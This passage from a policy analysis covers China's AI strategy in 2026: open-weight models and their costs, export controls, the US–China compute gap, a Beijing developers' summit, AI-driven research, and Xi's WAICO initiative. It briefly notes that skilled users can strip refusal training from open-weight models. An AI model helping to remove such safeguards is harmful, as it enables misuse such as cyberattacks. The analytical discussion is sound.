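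This fits Cai's idea that pressure moves people towards open models, but the method is crude. Jin and colleagues used the time of day to infer developers' locations and assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China, so the Chinese group must have included many people in Europe and India. Most of the events were also chip restrictions, so they can't show what would happen if Washington banned Chinese models.

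The same study gives mixed evidence on whether developers stay with open models and build on them. Adapted versions often match or beat the originals, so outsiders are improving the models. For one pair of small models, Jin and colleagues found 207 adaptations of Qwen and 55 of Llama, which is made by the American company Meta. For a somewhat larger pair the order reversed, with 287 for Llama and 33 for Qwen. Chinese developers also kept increasing their adoption of both Chinese and American models for longer than American developers did. Much of the ecosystem is therefore in China, though Di's strategy depends more on developers in third countries.

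American patents almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, though they often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues think patents understate the use of Chinese technology because companies' lawyers prefer not to name it. Publication delays may also explain the gap, since the patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing and DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

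The evidence is much weaker for the third countries that matter most to Di. Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, said Chinese models were processing about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion in early 2024 (BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026)), but the figure doesn't separate foreign use from Chinese use. DeepSeek's popularity on OpenRouter shows that people choose it when they can compare models freely, but it doesn't show where they live. Zheng quotes Paul Triolo, who thinks China has a significant advantage in developing countries because its models cost less and Huawei has already built much of those countries' digital infrastructure. He may well be right, and this advantage would be the best argument for Di's plan, but his claim is an analyst's judgement rather than a count of customers.

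The competition seems to bother American companies. A commentator in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) argued that their chief executives would be unlikely to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious threat. It is less clear that Chinese models have forced American prices down. The clearest price change at K3's launch was an increase by Moonshot itself. Constellation Research's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3* also points to price pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI from two other American companies, SpaceXAI and Meta, so Chinese developers wouldn't be solely responsible for any fall.

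### Who pays?

A company that gives away a model has difficulty recovering its development costs, because anyone can then sell access to the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $200 million to develop a model that costs 50 cents a task to run. A competitor who downloads it has no development costs and can charge 60 cents. If the developer has to match that price, it earns ten cents a task and needs two billion tasks to get its money back. By then it will have had to pay for several newer models. Moonshot reduced this problem a little by selling access to K3 for up to eleven days before it released the weights.

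BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank, finds that China's AI industry is not very profitable because companies that publish open models are mostly counting on future revenue. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* likewise calls the long-term viability of their business strategies uncertain, and adds that government support has played a substantial role but may not continue. Di's comparison with manufacturing fails on revenue, because a factory that sells cheap shoes is still paid for every pair.

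Di would answer that the state should cover the losses, and a state can do so for a long time. But subsidies can't buy chips that nobody will sell. Zheng reports that shortages of computing power already limit how quickly companies can meet demand, and success abroad would make them worse because every customer who uses a model through a Chinese online service takes up Chinese capacity.

China's supply of computing power may also get tighter. In late 2026 Washington closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centers, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. Rhodium estimates that the United States will have seven times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2027 if Washington takes a lenient, deal-making approach, and 12 times as much if it enforces its controls strictly. Third countries could free up China's chips by running Chinese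 models on their own computers, but China would then lose the data and most of the revenue.

### Safety and trust

A company that runs a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can then use the model for cyberattacks. Developers can train a model to refuse, but a skilled user can often undo the training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is optimistic about research into better protection, but notes that private companies currently have little incentive to do it and that any safeguard will withstand only so much tampering.

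Some customers will like a permissive model. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* counts it as an advantage that K3 will accept many requests that Claude Fable 5 refuses. But one serious attack using a Chinese model could turn governments against all Chinese models. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese digital policy at Leiden University, told Zheng that rich Western countries' lack of trust is China's biggest structural disadvantage, and Di's talk of using AI exports to collect the world's data wouldn't reassure those countries.

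### Beijing's own limits

Chinese security officials also worry about misuse. In July 2026 they talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Xi Jinping publicly praised open source the same month. The heads of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models, but Graylin's group thought the agreement on openness might be less durable than the labs believed.

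China's commerce ministry published a draft on October 16 that would control exports of 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services, but companies would face controls on installing models containing restricted technology abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software flaws.

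So far the ministry has applied this gently. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax took no more than a week to complete the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the rules were still a draft. Public consultation closed on November 15.

The draft's line between access and transfer fits oddly with Di's strategy. It leaves his third step alone, because online services bring in the data and money. But it puts a government office between developers and the free weights that are supposed to attract them. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but is making clear that it can. That alone may put off cautious buyers. They would keep any weights they had already downloaded,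 but models go out of date quickly, and buyers who can't count on the next version have much less reason to build on the current one.

Finding flaws in software is also one of the abilities that make a programming model useful. An engineer checking a hospital's software for weaknesses needs much the same skill from a model as an attacker does. If officials interpret the restriction broadly, China's best models could become the hardest to release openly.

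### The bubble in late 2026

Di compared American AI in 2025 with the internet boom of 1999. He wrote that most well-known AI companies other than Nvidia showed little prospect of profiting from the technology, and that Nvidia and its main customers were propping up one another's orders and valuations. He expected speculation to reach "hysteria" between 2026 and 2030, followed by a crash. He advised investors to sell and to hold gold, silver and Chinese currency.

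The crash he predicted had not happened by early December 2026. He could still be right, because his forecast period has four more years left, but a forecast covering such a long period is of little use to a government deciding what to spend this year.

His doubts about profits are still reasonable. Cai said in August that it was not yet clear whether the huge investment in American AI would produce stable profits and broad productivity gains. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported that businesses around the world were increasingly questioning what they paid for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

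His technical reason for expecting a crash has held up much worse. Di thought the market would collapse when investors realised that models would never reach the level of the top experts. Only about fourteen months later, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. This is a result in just one field, but it is now hard to describe AI as a technology that approaches expert ability without ever reaching it.

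Recursive self-improvement, the breakthrough Di dismissed, also matters for his foreign strategy. Rhodium describes the "full" version, in which models build their successors without human help, as not yet possible but perhaps near. Analysts disagree about whether it would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. Gradual effects would give China time to build up foreign markets, but if the leader pulls away, a large share of the market for weaker models would do little to protect China.

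A crash might not help China as much as Di expects. He recalls that the NASDAQ fell by more than 70% after the internet bubble burst. American companies still went on to dominate much of the internet. An AI crash would leave the data centers standing, and the surviving companies could buy them cheaply. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, suggests in her introduction to Di's essay that China may have its own AI bubble, although its economy tolerates inefficiency and falling profits better. If investors lost faith in AI in both countries at once, Chinese developers that give their models away would need state subsidies to survive, before they could spend anything on winning customers abroad.

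## Frontier developers on whether China can overtake: the January 2026 AGI-Next summit

Di Dongsheng's plan depends on Chinese developers staying close to the American frontier for years. Several leading developers publicly discussed their chances on January 10, 2026, at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit organised by Tsinghua University and Tang Jie's company Z.ai. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

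Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, called this a dangerous question, because speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20% and added that even this was very optimistic. He is sometimes quoted as putting the chance below 20%, possibly because Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) gave the industry leaders' estimate as "within 20%". But only Lin offered a figure, and both ChinaTalk's translated transcript and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) give it as 20%.

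Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI and joined the Chinese internet company Tencent, thought the probability of China overtaking the United States was "quite high". He said Chinese teams quickly reproduce what others discover and often improve on it, as they did in manufacturing and electric cars. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology similarly compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese apps such as WeChat became world leaders.

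In his speech earlier in the day, Tang had said the success of Chinese open models led some people to think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap "might still be widening". Most American models are closed, so a lead among open models is weak evidence of an overall lead. On the panel he was more hopeful, mainly because younger Chinese researchers take more risks than his generation did. He also thought the government could help by giving people like Lin more time for real innovation.

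Li ended the panel by appealing for more capital and compute for young researchers. The speakers therefore had some reason to emphasize what they lacked, although a company would be unlikely to advertise Lin's 20% figure.

### What Yao thinks China needs

China has plenty of electricity and builds infrastructure well, but Yao's optimism depended on it also getting better lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and better software for the chips. If Graylin's Chinese contacts are right, China will have its own version of the most advanced lithography machines around mid-2031, a few months after Li's forecast period ends.

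China also needs business customers who will pay. Yao described an employee with ten tasks a day. The best model completes eight or nine and a weaker one five or six, but the employee doesn't know which ones the weaker model got wrong, so somebody has to check them all. Many Americans would therefore rather pay $200 a month for the best model than $20 or $50 for the next best. Chinese companies are less willing to pay, and many Chinese teams look for customers abroad instead.

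This is a problem for both Huang Ping and Di, because they rely on customers who will accept a slightly weaker model. Yao agrees that most consumers will, since they mainly use a chatbot as an improved search engine. Customers who use models for skilled work are less willing to, and they bring in much of the money that pays for the next model.

Yao thought the hardest condition was finding enough people who would take big risks on new paradigms, meaning basic changes in how developers build AI. He said Chinese researchers prefer safer problems. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is very difficult, but once others had shown that it worked, Chinese teams were confident they could master it within months. Few researchers want to work on long-term memory or continual learning, because nobody knows whether that work will succeed. He thought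 this was partly because Chinese labs started later than OpenAI and have had less time to build a research culture.

Li also asked which company would most likely lead the next paradigm if one emerged in 2027, and Yao named OpenAI. He must therefore expect that if a Chinese company does lead, it will do so by taking up someone else's breakthrough and developing it better, which is overtaking on the curve. A Chinese company could become the world's best that way, but it would still depend on others to find the next paradigm.

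### Liang Wenfeng on imitation

DeepSeek did not attend the summit, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had argued for originality in a July 2024 interview with Waves (暗涌), a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. He said the real gap between China and the United States was between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years people often cited, and that China would always be a follower if that didn't change. He said Chinese companies had got used to making money from applications of other people's inventions. He thought that as China grew richer, it should start contributing inventions of its own.

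Liang also said that Chinese innovators lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people more than they lacked capital. His own company's main problem was the American ban on advanced chips. Huang Ping's diagnosis is much the same, but he would build on China's strength in applications, whereas Liang wants to end the dependence that this strength creates.

DeepSeek's record only partly supports Liang. Its V2 model, released two months before the interview, used a new design that greatly reduced the memory a model needs while processing text. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, which had already shown that the approach worked. DeepSeek then showed how to build such a model cheaply and published the method. Its engineers developed original methods but mostly followed OpenAI's direction, which is the pattern Yao described.

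### What Lin's compute gap does to research

Lin based his low estimate mainly on compute. He said the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much as China. He was more concerned about how companies use it. OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models, while his own side used most of its compute to deliver what it had promised customers.

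As a hypothetical example, suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese lab has 10 units and uses a fifth for research. The American lab then has 50 units for research and the Chinese lab has two, so a tenfold gap in total compute becomes a 25-fold gap in the compute used to produce new ideas. At the far end of Lin's range, where the Chinese lab has one unit in total, the research gap is 250-fold.

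A later estimate suggests that Lin was about right for start-ups and too pessimistic for the largest Chinese company. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites a December report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft. According to the report, OpenAI and Anthropic will each control compute equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has but only five times as much as ByteDance's main AI research team has.

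Lin also saw a possible advantage in being poor, because rich labs waste chips on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to make their algorithms and hardware work well together. Kyle Chan made a similar point to a US House committee in April 2026. He said American labs also work on efficiency, but that it is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

Lin gave an example from his own experience of how easily a company can miss this kind of opportunity. In 2021, Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether in three years AI models would still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models. They asked because a new chip takes about three years to develop. Lin replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. The Transformer did remain standard, and he regrets not pushing the chip team harder.

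### How fast better algorithms make up for fewer chips

Algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer can reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the training compute that it took a year earlier. If a lab has 1/*r* of the compute that the leader used for a particular model, it can match that model after

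ln(*r*) / ln(6) years

A lab with a tenth of the compute needs about 1.3 years, and one with a hundredth needs about 2.6. The answer is quite sensitive to the rate of improvement:

| Yearly gain | With a tenth of the compute | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (the lab learns only some of the new methods) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues' estimate) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
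| 12-fold (the lab also doubles its compute every year) | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

The calculation assumes that:

- the smaller lab gets each improvement as soon as the leader does, whether by inventing, reading or copying it;
- its data and staff are as good as the leader's;
- the improvements work as well with a small amount of compute as with a large one;
- the sixfold rate continues.

The first assumption is the most doubtful, because the best American labs don't publish most of their methods. And by the time the smaller lab matches an existing model, the leader has released a better one.

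DeepSeek is much less far behind than the formula predicts. With a 36th of the compute, it should lag by two years, but CAISI measured the gap at about eight months in April 2026. At a sixfold yearly gain, eight months corresponds to only about a 3.3-fold difference in compute. DeepSeek may put a larger share of its compute into its main training run, whereas American companies use a lot of theirs to serve customers. It may also have learned from American models through distillation, as Anthropic alleges.

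The opposing side gained strong support on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

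That amount of training is within China's reach. Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, each of which can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. If they all trained one model at 40% of that speed, they would finish 10^26 calculations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips might not run that efficiently for so long, but even at 10% of full speed the training would take less than five months.

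But Kaplan's statement also supports Lin's argument. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, most of which fail, and every experiment uses compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A Chinese lab probably has enough compute to train one model as large as the American ones, but it is much less able to run the thousands of trials that show which model is worth training.

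### The forecasts against the record of 2026

For most of 2026, Tang's worry that the gap was widening looked wrong. In January, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was fifth in Artificial Analysis's general ranking, only four points behind the leader. Z.ai and DeepSeek also had models in the top ten. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year.

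In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which took second place in a ranking for building user interfaces for websites and apps. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts calculated that the performance gap between Chinese and American models fell to 6% that month, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In July, Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5.

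By December 8, no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis' top ten. Huxiu reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, so the gap had grown from four points in January to 18.

A change in the test explains some of the gap's rise from four points to 18. On October 27, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, in which questions or answers that aren't public count for 60% of the score, up from 45%. Four complex agent tasks, in which a model has to work on its own for some time, now make up 55%. The gap was already 12 points when this version appeared, so the rise doesn't represent a loss of 14 points in eleven months.

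The new test probably gives a better picture of what models can do, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. The biggest differences are in the kind of work AI companies want to automate. In the test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. In software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% and the same DeepSeek model, the best open one tested, scored 28%.

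The remaining six points reflect real progress by the Americans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November. On the same version of the test, the best American score rose by seven points in a little over a month and the best Chinese score by one. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on December 2, scored ten points more than its predecessor but still reached only 42. In late November, Ahmed (2026) had warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

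Price comparisons have also become less favorable to China. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4 cost $5.08. Other Chinese models are surely cheaper than GLM-5.4, but a business that follows Yao's logic has little reason to pay five times as much for a weaker model.

The year fits Lin's view better than Yao's. Chinese developers closed most of the gap on familiar tests, then fell back when the tests became harder and the Americans released new models. But one good month for American companies can't settle a question about 2029 to 2031, and the ranking could look quite different after the next few Chinese releases.

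### Tang's second forecast

Five months after the summit, Tang sounded far more confident. Elon Musk had replied to a post on X about when China might have a rival to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, writing "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Tang answered that it "won't take that long" (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Later accounts made Tang's reply more specific than it was. Shen (2026), in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*, reasonably took Tang to mean before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, published in July, said he had promised a model equal to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed the White House. Tang's reply didn't mention Mythos or give a date, and Musk was answering a question about Fable 5. The difference matters because a Chinese model could match Fable 5 on ordinary office work long before it matched Mythos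 at breaking into computers.

Tang was nearly right about general ability within a month, when Kimi K3 came out. So far he looks wrong about harder work, since K3 did far worse than the best American models in the government hacking tests that July. As of December 8, no later Chinese model had shown the jump in hacking ability needed to reach Mythos's level.

Tang's change of tone may be sincere, because GLM-5.2 had done better than most people expected. But he posted his reply within days of the model's release, when his company had good reason to want attention. His January remark deserves a little more weight because he was warning a room of Chinese researchers against complacency, which went against his own interests.

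### When AI speeds up AI research

All these estimates assume that people do AI research at a fairly steady pace. Recursive self-improvement would change that. The term covers everything from AI that helps engineers write code to AI that builds its successor without them. In each case, better models speed up the research that produces still better models.

*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) explains why this idea dominates American thinking about China. If automated research decides the contest, whoever starts it first wins, and China's strengths in robots, cheap models and adoption hardly matter.

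Suppose, for example, that AI doubles the speed of research at any lab whose models reach a certain level. An American lab reaches that level today, and a Chinese lab, still working at the old speed, reaches it eight months later. In those eight months the American lab makes as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old speed, so the difference in ability doubles.

If the Chinese lab now gets the same boost, it is still only eight months behind by the calendar. It may not get that boost, because AI systems that do research need chips, both to run and for their experiments. If a chip shortage makes its research only one and a half times as fast, it needs almost 11 months to cover what the American lab covered in eight. A small lag then grows in calendar time too, and each further speed-up increases the amount of progress that a month's lag represents. A country that mainly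 wants to avoid coercion would have to consider what a rival could do with such a lead, such as finding software flaws that nobody else can find or repair.

Huxiu reports that Claude, under human supervision, led less than 1% of Anthropic's model development tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August. At OpenAI, AI agents did half a working day's work per researcher per day in May and 5.7 days' work in October.

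According to another OpenAI figure in the same article, each active experimenter ran only 1.68 times as many experiments in the four weeks to October 18 as in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the baselines differ and the experiments may have become larger. But agent work grew about elevenfold, so something else must now be limiting research, probably compute or the attention of the people in charge. That makes a sudden runaway less likely, but it doesn't help China much, because China lacks compute.

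Yao had told the summit that this kind of self-improvement was already happening, citing Claude, which he said had written 95% of the code for its own project. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Lin thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers without learning much on its own, because training a model could become a standard procedure. He said progress seems linear to the people doing the work, even when it seems explosive to the public. If they are right, China has time to respond to each step, but must do so quickly.

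### How Chinese developers pursue it

Many Chinese scientists imagine AI improving itself by interacting with the physical world. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, describes building a "brain" that understands language, images and physical objects, then giving it hands and feet so it can act, observe what happens, and use the result to change itself. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, argues that a machine must gain its own experience to surpass people, because existing data can only teach it what they have already expressed.

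According to Qian, Alibaba and the financial technology company Ant Group have released models meant to control robots, and local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. But Chinese companies are taking different approaches. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, while ByteDance and Tencent have invested more in world models, which predict how surroundings will respond to an action.

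The physical loop suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, but it is slow. A program can test code thousands of times in an afternoon, while a robot takes about as long as a person to pour a cup of tea. Lin pointed out that AI drug discovery has the same problem, because people still have to run the laboratory experiments. If the software loop works as American labs expect, it could be far ahead before the physical loop gets going.

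Qian suspects that each country's theory reflects what it already has. Chinese scientists are drawn to a route where robots and factories matter more than chips, and Americans to one where chips are decisive. That is a reason to be sceptical of both theories, but it doesn't make them equally likely to be true. So far, the software loop has produced much more measurable progress.

Chinese labs are also working on that loop, usually under another name. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published research on a system that records how AI agents use their tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute said the system had also found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Designs that work in small trials may fail in large models, so the number alone means little, but this is still AI research done by AI. The institute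 presented the research as work on agents for the government's AI Plus programme.

MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither MiniMax nor the Shanghai institute mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating the work is useful whatever a company believes about human-level AI. An analyst who searches Chinese speeches and plans for that term will therefore miss much of this automation.

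MiniMax is also a useful test of how far automated coding can take a company. Ten months after that announcement, it had the highest-ranked Chinese model but trailed Anthropic, whose engineers were also automating their work, by 18 points. When both sides can generate ideas and code easily, the lab with more chips can test more of them.

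## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech and the bid to lead on AI rules

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on how the world should govern AI. He had sent a letter to the first conference in 2018 but had never attended (Thome, 2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*). Outsiders knew his most detailed earlier remarks on AI only from summaries of Politburo sessions, but the state news agency Xinhua published this speech in full, in English as Xi's *Full text* (2026).

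### What Xi said

Xi asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found this notable because some analysts had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep giving models away.

He also said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". China has long made the second complaint about American technology controls, though Xi didn't name the United States when he made it.

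On safety, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control" (失控). He was more pointed in the Chinese wording of the bilingual text from Yunnan province's foreign affairs office, which says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve those measures. Elsewhere the official English makes Xi sound more cautious than he was. It says China "lays great emphasis on safety and security", while the Chinese says China gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重).

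Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and a Chinese AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. He also promised AI application centres with six groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 per country even if they all went to the 37 countries that had joined China's new AI organisation by November.

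### What he left out

Xi said nothing about chips, winning, overtaking anyone or building human-level AI. His only reference to the United States was to the 1956 workshop in New Hampshire where researchers first proposed the term "artificial intelligence".

Xi probably avoided talk of winning because of his audience. In April 2025 he had told the Politburo that China needed to "win superiority" in AI and master high-end chips. In the July 2026 speech he was asking foreign governments to resist domination by one country, and saying that he wanted China to be ahead would have undercut that appeal.

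The speech's omission of human-level AI is more informative, because the published summary of the Politburo session doesn't mention it either. The omission may also reflect a different idea of the goal. Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that by AGI they mean a system "smart enough to do human work", and that it is one long-term aim among several. A leader could support that aim in a speech about industry without using a special term for it.

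Kristy Loke, in the same group's report, calls the speech Xi's clearest statement yet of what China wants from AI, which is to take part, lead and share the benefits, all through openness. She thinks the speech implicitly rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. She may be right, but China is several months behind and so has an incentive to play down a lead of that size.

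### A new organisation and two plans

The main result of the conference was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's premier had proposed it in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Algeria* (2026). Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement the day before Xi spoke. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

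Xinhua listed three areas of work:

- helping developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation;
- matching countries' needs with suppliers, promoting projects like those of China's AI Plus programme, and building open-source projects together;
- supporting the United Nations and its existing agreements on digital technology.

WAICO seems to have little power over its members. Xinhua called it a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said membership would not affect a country's dealings with others or put "unnecessary" constraints on its AI. The agreement covers decision-making, but Xinhua's summary doesn't explain how members will make decisions. The summary lists sovereign equality as a principle, which may or may not mean one vote per country.

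The promise not to constrain anyone makes WAICO easy to join but leaves unclear how WAICO could get a reluctant member to follow a rule.

Two Chinese agencies published plans at about the same time. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised "global public scientific goods" for the Global South (broadly, developing countries) in its AI Development Cooperation Action Plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that one section of the initiative is about "respecting diverse governance models". A government could presumably support the initiative and keep its own rules, just as China would keep its censorship.

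AI agents may be China's best opportunity to shape rules, because so little about them is settled. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard participants in Shanghai ask whether an agent should have legal liability, and which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries interact. A country that proposes a workable standard early doesn't have to persuade others to abandon an older one.

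### How a country that is behind could lead on rules

Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory and little prospect of getting one. They want AI they can afford and some influence over how others use it. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gave the official version of this argument in November, saying that AI governance lagged behind the technology, was badly fragmented and seriously underrepresented developing countries.

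China can offer these countries access to its models and a place in an organisation they helped to found. If they train their officials in China, adopt Chinese technical formats and support Chinese proposals elsewhere, Chinese rules could spread even while American models remain better. American companies might eventually have to follow those rules to sell to these countries. Schaefer describes this as a bet that governments priced out of the best American models, and tired of rules they didn't write, will find a Shanghai-based alternative attractive. She adds that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies haven't been especially successful, although this offer is better than most.

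The strategy works much better for technical standards than for limits on how developers train or test frontier models. Technical standards affect any company that wants to sell in a country that adopts them. Limits on frontier models matter only if the countries with leading developers accept them, and China is the only such country among WAICO's known members. A WAICO limit on dangerous training would therefore restrain Chinese labs but not American ones. Several people at the conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's role in nuclear matters. Such a standard could affect frontier development, but it would need Washington's agreement.

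A new organisation could also add to the fragmentation that Economic Daily complains about. The UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, where Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a fund to give poorer countries skills, data and affordable compute. Graylin sets out two readings of WAICO's overlap with this work. In the first, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, WAICO and the UN fund would do much the same work and could join forces. He thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do, so he recommends that Western countries engage with WAICO, perhaps as observers. This makes sense, because a training course can help an official from Togo while also promoting Huawei.

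### The American package

Washington is also trying to spread its standards, as part of the complete AI package that the 2025 AI Action Plan offers to allies. In late 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a framework for cooperation on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India, according to Ng and Chan (2026) in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*. The consultant George Chen, quoted in the same article, sees WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

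The United States has the best models and can supply the chips to run them, but under its package, other countries are mainly buyers. China offers membership in WAICO and cheap open models, but it can supply much less hardware. If WAICO's members ask for data centers rather than seminars, China's chip shortage could become embarrassing.

Joining WAICO doesn't necessarily force a government to choose between China and the United States. Under WAICO's assurance about dealings with others, a member can attend meetings in Shanghai and still fill its data centers with Nvidia chips. Membership is therefore a poor measure of Chinese influence, and whose models a country's ministries and hospitals use would be a better one.

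American restrictions could still push countries towards China. *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI* (Ma, Feng and Liu, 2026) notes that Washington limits foreign access to top AI models as well as to advanced chips. A government that can't get the best American model has less to lose by adopting a Chinese one. But Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models the same month, which makes Xi's promise of openness less dependable.

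### Who has joined

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), China's first partners were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries, including Algeria and South Africa, and twelve Asian countries, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

Eight more countries signed on July 30 and 31: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). This brought the total to at least 37. On November 9 the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun put it at 38, so at most one more country joined over the next three months.

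Members that sign the agreement still have to ratify it. China was the first to do so, when its legislature approved the agreement on November 6. Xi had announced in July that WAICO had "come into being", but Guo was still talking about preparations to set it up.

Refusals are harder to identify, because a government can decline simply by not signing. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of the governments that came did not join that week. Graylin found no major Western democracy among the first 29. India may be the most important absentee. It is the most populous developing country and has joined Pax Silica, and neither Chinese officials nor the press have named it as a WAICO member.

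Thome notes that Elon Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had spoken at earlier conferences, also did not come in 2026. But the Shanghai government counted 432 foreign speakers at the meeting.

### Can Beijing speak for developing countries?

There is some evidence that China knows what these governments want. In the more than 1,500 submissions the UN received for its Geneva meeting, most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building their own ability to use AI, which is also the first item on WAICO's list. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large democracies with independent foreign policies, so WAICO is not made up only of China's political friends.

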